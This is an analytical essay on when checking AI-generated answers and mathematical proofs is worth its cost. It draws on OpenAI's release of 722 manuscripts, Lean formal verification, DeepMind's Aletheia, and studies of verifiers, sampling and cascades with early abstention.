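On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model on 372 mathematical problems. About 45% came with some Lean code. The next day, it withdrew three of the manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. According to Xena, none of the three had Lean code.

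The three withdrawals are weak statistical evidence for formal checking, because they came from a single error and more than half of the manuscripts had no code. A better argument is that the kernel would reject a proof that depends on a wrong sign. If OpenAI had released only manuscripts whose main theorem had a checked proof, it would have withheld these three, but also more than half of the others, most of which may well be correct.

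A paper can come with Lean code that doesn't check its main result. Of 290 theorems with code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did. One paper is meant to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only one of the paper's corollaries, so Lean has not checked the proof of the conjecture. A release rule would therefore have to compare the formal statement with the paper's main theorem. As of mid-November, no one had done this systematically for the whole release, although the blog's author saw no reason to expect failures. Retraction Watch reports that OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, and that some of the changes corrected statements or clarified assumptions.

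*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) notes that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and released results on only 372 of them (9%). OpenAI counts 63% of those 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases.

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the computation for an average result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that this costs between $100 and $1,000. A proof check that runs on an ordinary computer costs almost nothing by comparison.

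Very large proofs are an exception because they can take a lot of memory to check. When Anthropic formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of Lean, the Xena post's author tried to compile the code and ran out of memory. Compiling it took a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, which Anthropic provided. Producing a formal proof usually takes more resources than checking it, and can also delay a release. The post's author has the impression that OpenAI published its results before finishing some of the formalisations.

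### Aletheia and proofs in prose

Google DeepMind's mathematics agent Aletheia avoids the work of formalisation by writing proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) describes a loop in which a generator writes a proof, a verifier looks for errors and a reviser corrects them. A system like this can abstain if no proof passes the verifier. But the verifier is itself a language model and can make mistakes, so its approval doesn't establish that a proof is valid, whereas acceptance by a proof assistant's kernel does.

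In February 2026, eleven mathematicians released ten lemmas from their current research as a test called First Proof. Most of the expert assessors accepted Aletheia's proofs of six lemmas, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*. Reviewers judged about five of the solutions from an internal OpenAI model correct. In a separate study of 700 open problems posed by Paul Erdős, Aletheia solved four without human help.

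These totals count only the problems Aletheia solved, so they aren't enough to judge how well it abstains. If it withheld an answer on the other four lemmas, its selective accuracy was 100% at 60% coverage, but if it gave wrong proofs for all four, its selective accuracy was 60% at full coverage. The difference matters even more for the Erdős problems, where mathematicians would have to read every wrong proof to find the four right ones.

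The 2026 study *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* shows how a verifier that reads prose can reject a valid proof. A verification agent examined one valid and one invalid proof from Aletheia, and in all three runs it failed to validate the valid one. That proof relied on an assumption of linearity that a human expert would take for granted. When the researchers stated the assumption and supplied a sketch of the solution, the agent raised two possible flaws and correctly dismissed one as a false alarm. A system working on an open problem has no solution sketch to give its verifier. A Lean proof would need the assumption written into the formal statement, where a mathematician could check whether it belongs in the question.

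## When a check is worth its cost

Checking a finished Lean proof usually takes almost no compute, while having a model read and question a long argument can take more than producing the answer did. Six numbers determine whether either check is worth running. An answer has probability p of being right. Giving a right answer is worth v, giving a wrong one does harm c, and abstaining counts as zero. The check has a false-accept rate f, a false-reject rate r and a cost k.

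Without a check, the system either releases the answer or abstains, whichever is better, so the value per answer is

max(0, pv − (1 − p)c)

With the check, the system releases only the answers that pass, and the value is

p(1 − r)v − (1 − p)fc − k

The check is worth running if the second value is higher. Earlier sections used penalties of 5 for an error and 1 for an abstention. These correspond to v = 1 and c = 4, because a right answer lowers the penalty by 1 compared with abstaining, and a wrong answer raises it by 4.

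The table applies the rule to a check that accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, with v = 1.

| p | c | Value without a check | Value with a free check | Most the check is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 10 | 0 (abstain) | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 0.80 | 1 | 0.60 (answer) | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| 0.98 | 1 | 0.96 (answer) | 0.878 | less than nothing |

In the first row, errors are so harmful that the system shouldn't answer at all without a check. In the second, out of every 100 answers, the check stops 16 of the 20 wrong ones and withholds 8 of the 80 right ones. In the third, it stops 1.6 wrong answers and withholds 9.8 right ones per 100, so it does damage even if it is free.

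If a right answer saves someone a minute of work worth 50 cents, the check is worth up to 16 cents in the first setting and 4 cents in the second. The ten-call search procedure in *SAGE* cost less than half a cent per answer. When a right answer is worth 50 cents, withholding right answers usually loses more money than the check costs to run.

### Why to check only the uncertain answers

With c = 1, a free check with these error rates helps only when p is between 0.18 and 0.89. Below that range, too many of the answers that pass are wrong, and above it, the check withholds too many right answers. Raising k to 0.05 narrows the range to between 0.23 and 0.83. With c = 10, a free check helps when p is between 0.69 and 0.99, so when errors do more harm, the answers worth checking are those with higher confidence. For a check that never errs, the range runs from k/v to 1 − k/c, which matches the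 two thresholds Kiyani and colleagues derived.

Suppose half of a system's answers have a 98% chance of being right and the other half have a 62% chance, an average of 80%. With c = 1, checking all of them gains 0.08 per answer before subtracting the cost of checking, as in the second row. Checking only the doubtful half gains 0.12 per answer and costs half as much. An internal signal that takes little compute is therefore useful even alongside a good external check, because it can identify the doubtful half.

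A check is worth most when p equals c/(v + c), the point at which releasing the answer and abstaining have equal value. There it is worth

(1 − f − r) × vc/(v + c)

before its price. If f and r add up to 1 or more, the check accepts wrong answers at least as readily as right ones and has no worth at any p.

The error rates in this formula have to be measured on the kind of answers the system will check. In Sedoc and colleagues' cross-examination with the stricter prompt, the verifier accepted 116 of the 158 right answers and 13 of the 40 wrong ones, so r was 27% and f was 33%. On the 56 questions where the model's eight samples disagreed, it accepted 13 of 33 right answers and 9 of 23 wrong ones, or 39% of each. An operator with c = 1 who applied the overall rates to those 56 questions would expect the check to gain 0.12 per answer, but it would lose 0.11. The samples are small, but they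 suggest that the verifier was least useful on the answers that most needed checking.

Rates measured on easier questions may not carry over to harder ones either. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports the acceptance rates behind the poor results on Humanity's Last Exam. Claude Haiku accepted 32.1% of Claude Sonnet's wrong answers and 25.0% of its right ones, so 1 − f − r is −0.07. Gemini accepted 36.9% of GPT's wrong answers and 73.5% of its right ones, so 1 − f − r is 0.37.

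### Thinking again or thinking longer

Some checks change the answer instead of withholding it, so they can spoil right answers as well as fix wrong ones. Suppose a share p of the answers are right before the check, and the check fixes a share g of the wrong answers and spoils a share d of the right ones. According to Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, the check raises accuracy when p < g/(g + d).

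These rates varied a lot between tasks in Dip and colleagues' experiments with their system, SEVRA. The first attempt had a limit of 4,096 tokens. The table gives fixed and spoiled answers as percentages of all questions, with the fixed percentages calculated from the other figures.

| Task | Method | Fixed | Spoiled | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | First attempt only | – | – | 59.0% | 4,313 |
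| MATH | Check every answer | 18.7% | 2.2% | 75.5% | 8,125 |
| MATH | Check selected answers | 18.3% | 1.0% | 76.3% | 7,104 |
| MATH | First attempt with twice the limit | – | – | 76.0% | 5,124 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | First attempt only | – | – | 93.4% | 1,180 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | Check every answer | 1.3% | 1.3% | 93.4% | 2,932 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | Check selected answers | 1.1% | 0% | 94.5% | 1,335 |
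| School mathematics (GSM8K) | First attempt with twice the limit | – | – | 94.5% | 1,157 |
| Commonsense questions | First attempt only | – | – | 76.5% | 2,234 |
| Commonsense questions | Check every answer | 1.8% | 5.9% | 72.3% | 4,794 |
| Commonsense questions | Vote of five samples | 3.5% | 1.6% | 78.4% | 11,343 |

On the commonsense questions, checking corrected 7.5% of the wrong answers and made 7.8% of the right ones wrong. At those rates, checking would raise accuracy only for a model that was right less than 49% of the time, and this model was right 76% of the time before checking.

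On MATH, a longer first attempt used about 4,800 extra tokens for each additional right answer, compared with about 16,100 for selective checking and 23,100 for checking everything. Most of this difference comes from the original token limit. About 45% of the first attempts had reached it, and checking raised accuracy on those from 11.9% to 48.7%. Checking everything lowered accuracy from 98.2% to 97.8% on the attempts that had finished normally.

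Dip and colleagues also compared two ways of reviewing an answer, with nearly equal token use. The model scored 73.6% with 7,064 tokens when it continued and revised the selected attempts, and 76.3% with 7,104 tokens when it had to run specific tests on the answer.

### Checking against extra samples

The closest equal-budget test of selective answering appears in *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues, 2026). In the system tested, one model rewrites an answer as a chain of small steps, each backed by a citation, a calculation or a fact from the question. Judge models then check each step, and the system releases the answer only if the whole chain passes, sometimes after repairs. The main version used open models with 14 and 20 billion parameters on 100 GPQA questions.

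The alternative used the tokens to draw more samples from the answering model and released an answer only when the samples agreed. The last column applies the rule with v = 1 and c = 4, before subtracting the price of the tokens.

| Method | Tokens written | Tokens read and written | Coverage | Selective accuracy | Value per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step checking | 44,761 | 116,389 | 35% | 87.6% | 13 |
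| 8 samples, all agree | 42,272 | 48,632 | 35% | 82.9% | 5 |
| 19 samples, all that answered agree | 100,396 | 115,501 | 47% | 85.1% | 12 |
| 30 samples, all that answered agree | 158,520 | 182,370 | 41% | 92.7% | 26 |

Step checking beat eight samples by 4.8 points of selective accuracy, but the 95% interval runs from −8.2 to 18.5, so the experiment doesn't show which is better. The result also depends on how the budgets are matched. Eight samples match step checking in tokens written, but it takes 19 to match it in total tokens read and written. At the illustrative prices used earlier, 1 unit per token read and 5 per token written, about 11 samples would cost the same as step checking.

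Over three runs of the 100 questions, the system withheld 195 answers, and in 112 of those cases the process had stalled or failed without reaching a verdict. In a weaker version of the system, replacing only the model that rewrites the answers raised coverage from 14.5% to 30.0%. An operator may therefore be able to lower the false-reject rate substantially without improving the judges.

The same system helped little on questions the model could already answer. On 100 MATH problems, the first answers were right 96.7% of the time. Step checking raised that to 98.5%, but the system then answered only 86.7% of the problems. For every 100 problems, it withheld about 11 right answers to avoid 2 wrong ones. Even if the check is free, that is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than 5.6 times as much harm as a right answer does good. With the 14-billion-parameter model in every role, that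 threshold was about 18 times.

Other equal-budget studies test ways to choose among several answers, with systems that never abstain. Yang and colleagues counted the dollar cost of every call and had each of five models write three answers to a problem, then pick one. On mathematics, picking gave 186 right answers out of 292, compared with 182 for voting, a difference that could be due to chance. Voting cost 12 to 21% less.

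On programming tasks, the model's own choice of program was correct 376 times out of 500. Picking the program that passed the most examples given in the task was correct 453 times, again for less money. Most of the gap arose because the system submitted nothing when the model returned no usable choice. Submitting the first available program in those cases would have raised the model's total to 437 at no extra cost.

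An operator can also spend the money on a better answering model. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 52 of 60 mathematics problems by writing three answers and judging them, at $0.176 per problem. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 57 by answering once, at $0.103 per problem. DeepSeek charges half as much off-peak, which makes its version slightly cheaper than Claude's.

Verification compares much better with sampling when the verifier scores a solution without generating text. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to score a solution in a single pass. Scoring 32 solutions from a 32-billion-parameter model added 2% to the computation. On AIME 2025, a set of hard competition problems, adding the scores to a vote among the solutions raised accuracy from 66.6% to 69.1%. Choosing the highest-scoring solution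 without a vote gave only 60.8%, so the scorer was mainly useful for correcting the vote.

A verifier that wrote out its reasoning used over 50% more computation to check the 32 solutions once than the answering model used to write them. This fits the finding by Singhi and colleagues that written verification needed eight times as much computation as voting to match it. In their study, voting stopped improving at about 128 solutions, so verification became worthwhile only when adding more solutions helped little.

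How a verifier uses its tokens also matters. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) compares judging a whole proof repeatedly with splitting it into parts, proposing possible errors and testing each one. At similar token budgets and with a limit on false rejects, the second method caught at least as many wrong proofs at every budget shown, and generally more. The comparison doesn't show whether either check works better than writing more proofs.

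### The cases side by side

The table puts the main cases next to the best internal baseline available for each. Costs are in each study's own unit.

| Check | Task | Internal baseline | With the check | Added cost | Equal budget? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating the documents (Joren and colleagues) | HotpotQA, Gemma 27B | Model's own confidence | Over 10 points more selective accuracy at the high-accuracy end | Up to four passes of a 24-billion-parameter rater | No |
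| Web search when unsure (Badshah and colleagues) | TriviaQA, at most 20% of verdicts wrong | 87% coverage | 100% coverage | 55 searches and second judgements per 100 answers | No |
| Matching evidence to claims (Roh and Han) | 2Wiki, generated claims | Five-round limit: 18.7% right | 18.5% right | Verifier passes, but 0.3 to 0.4 fewer rounds | Roughly; no abstention |
| Claim filter (Rehman and Yeh) | Natural Questions, 80% target | None | Fully supported answers up from 65% to 78%, at 79% coverage | No model calls for scoring | No baseline |
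| Cross-examination (Sedoc and colleagues) | GPQA Diamond | Eight samples: 91.5% right at 72% coverage | 89.9% right at 65% coverage | About 6 calls, against 8 | No |
| Step checking (Gupta and colleagues) | GPQA | Eight samples: 82.9% right at 35% coverage | 87.6% right at 35% coverage | 44,761 tokens written | Yes, in tokens written |
| Another model's samples (Xue and colleagues) | Factual questions | Ten samples | AUROC up by 0.07 to 0.10 | Ten samples from a 70-billion-parameter model | No |
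| Pool of weak verifiers (Hajihashemi and Shen) | MATH | None | 73.3% solved, against 69.8% with the better single verifier | 0.308 assigned units per answer, against 0.343 | No baseline |
| Database lookup, then a model (*HALLMARK*) | References | GPT-5.1 from memory: 84% of false ones caught, 41% of real ones flagged | 97% caught, 4% flagged | A lookup for each, GPT-5.1 for 14% | No; fewer model calls than the baseline |
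| Second look (Dip and colleagues) | MATH | Longer first attempt: 76.0% right | 76.3% right | 7,104 tokens, against 5,124 | No; no abstention |
| Model as judge (Yang and colleagues) | Mathematics | Vote of three: 182 of 292 right | 186 right | Voting costs 12 to 21% less | No; no abstention |
| Small scorer (Montgomery and colleagues) | AIME 2025 | Vote of 32: 66.6% right | 69.1% right | 2% more computation | Nearly; no abstention |

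The four rows without abstention measure overall accuracy, so their gains can't be compared with gains in selective accuracy. The web-search row, which counts verdicts, and the gain in AUROC can't be compared with gains in selective accuracy either. Costs in calls, tokens and assigned units also can't be compared with each other.

The rule still works for comparing methods within a row. With c = 4, cross-examination is worth 0.09 less per question than eight samples, so it is worth choosing only if the two calls it saves are worth at least 9% of a right answer.

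A false reject means that a person checks a real reference needlessly. If 2% of references are false, the database lookup followed by GPT-5.1 is worthwhile, ignoring price, when missing a false reference is at least about twice as bad as a needless check. GPT-5.1 making its own lookups caught almost as many false references, but it flagged so many real ones that a miss would have to be about 24 times as bad as a needless check for this method to be worthwhile.

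### Abstaining before the expensive model runs

Answers below the useful range are too doubtful to be worth checking, so the system should drop them. The same idea applies to a cascade of models, in which a small model answers first and passes the question to a larger one if its confidence is low. *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention* (Zellinger, Liu and Thomson, 2025) tests whether the small model should also be able to abstain. With that option, the small model abstains below a lower confidence threshold, answers above a higher one, and passes on only the questions in between.

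Letting a small model abstain before a large one is called can save money because the two tend to struggle with the same questions. Suppose the large model would abstain on 30% of questions, and the small model flags a fifth of those in advance, with 80% of its flags correct. The chain then skips the large model on 7.5% of questions, including 1.5% that the large model would have answered. If the large model costs ten times as much as the small one, the total cost falls by 6.75% and the abstention rate rises from 30% to 31.5%.

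Zellinger and colleagues tested 16 pairs of Llama, GPT-4o and Qwen models, comparing chains in which both models could abstain with chains in which only the last one could. Changes in cost, errors and loss are relative. The loss is a weighted sum of errors, cost and abstentions, averaged over many weights for cost and abstention.

| Task | Cost | Errors | Abstention rate | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
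| School mathematics (GSM8K) | −4.1% | −6.8% | +3.7 points | −1.2% |
| Medical exams (MedMCQA) | −11.1% | −1.6% | +2.2 points | −1.9% |
| MMLU | −15.2% | −3.2% | +3.0 points | −3.2% |
| TriviaQA | −7.5% | −1.4% | +2.0 points | +2.0% |
| TruthfulQA | −19.7% | −2.4% | +2.5 points | −1.7% |
| News summaries (XSum) | −20.3% | −14.6% | +11.0 points | −7.3% |
| Average | −13.0% | −5.0% | +4.1 points | −2.2% |

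Some of the drop in errors comes from answering fewer questions. The averages also depend heavily on the news summaries. Without them, cost falls by 11.5%, errors by 3.1% and the loss by only 1.2%, while abstention rises by 2.7 points. The benefit was greatest when users cared a lot about cost and little about abstentions. Chains that began with one of the two smallest models and ended in the 405-billion-parameter Llama model saved about 21%, but their abstention rate was 10 to 11 points higher.

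On TriviaQA, early abstention increased the loss. This couldn't happen with ideal thresholds, because setting the small model's lower threshold to zero gives the ordinary chain. Zellinger and colleagues set the thresholds on about 300 examples, so they probably fitted the extra one partly to noise, and more labelled data might remove the increase. Early abstention also requires access to the inside of the chain, so anyone who buys a chain as a closed service can only filter the final answers.
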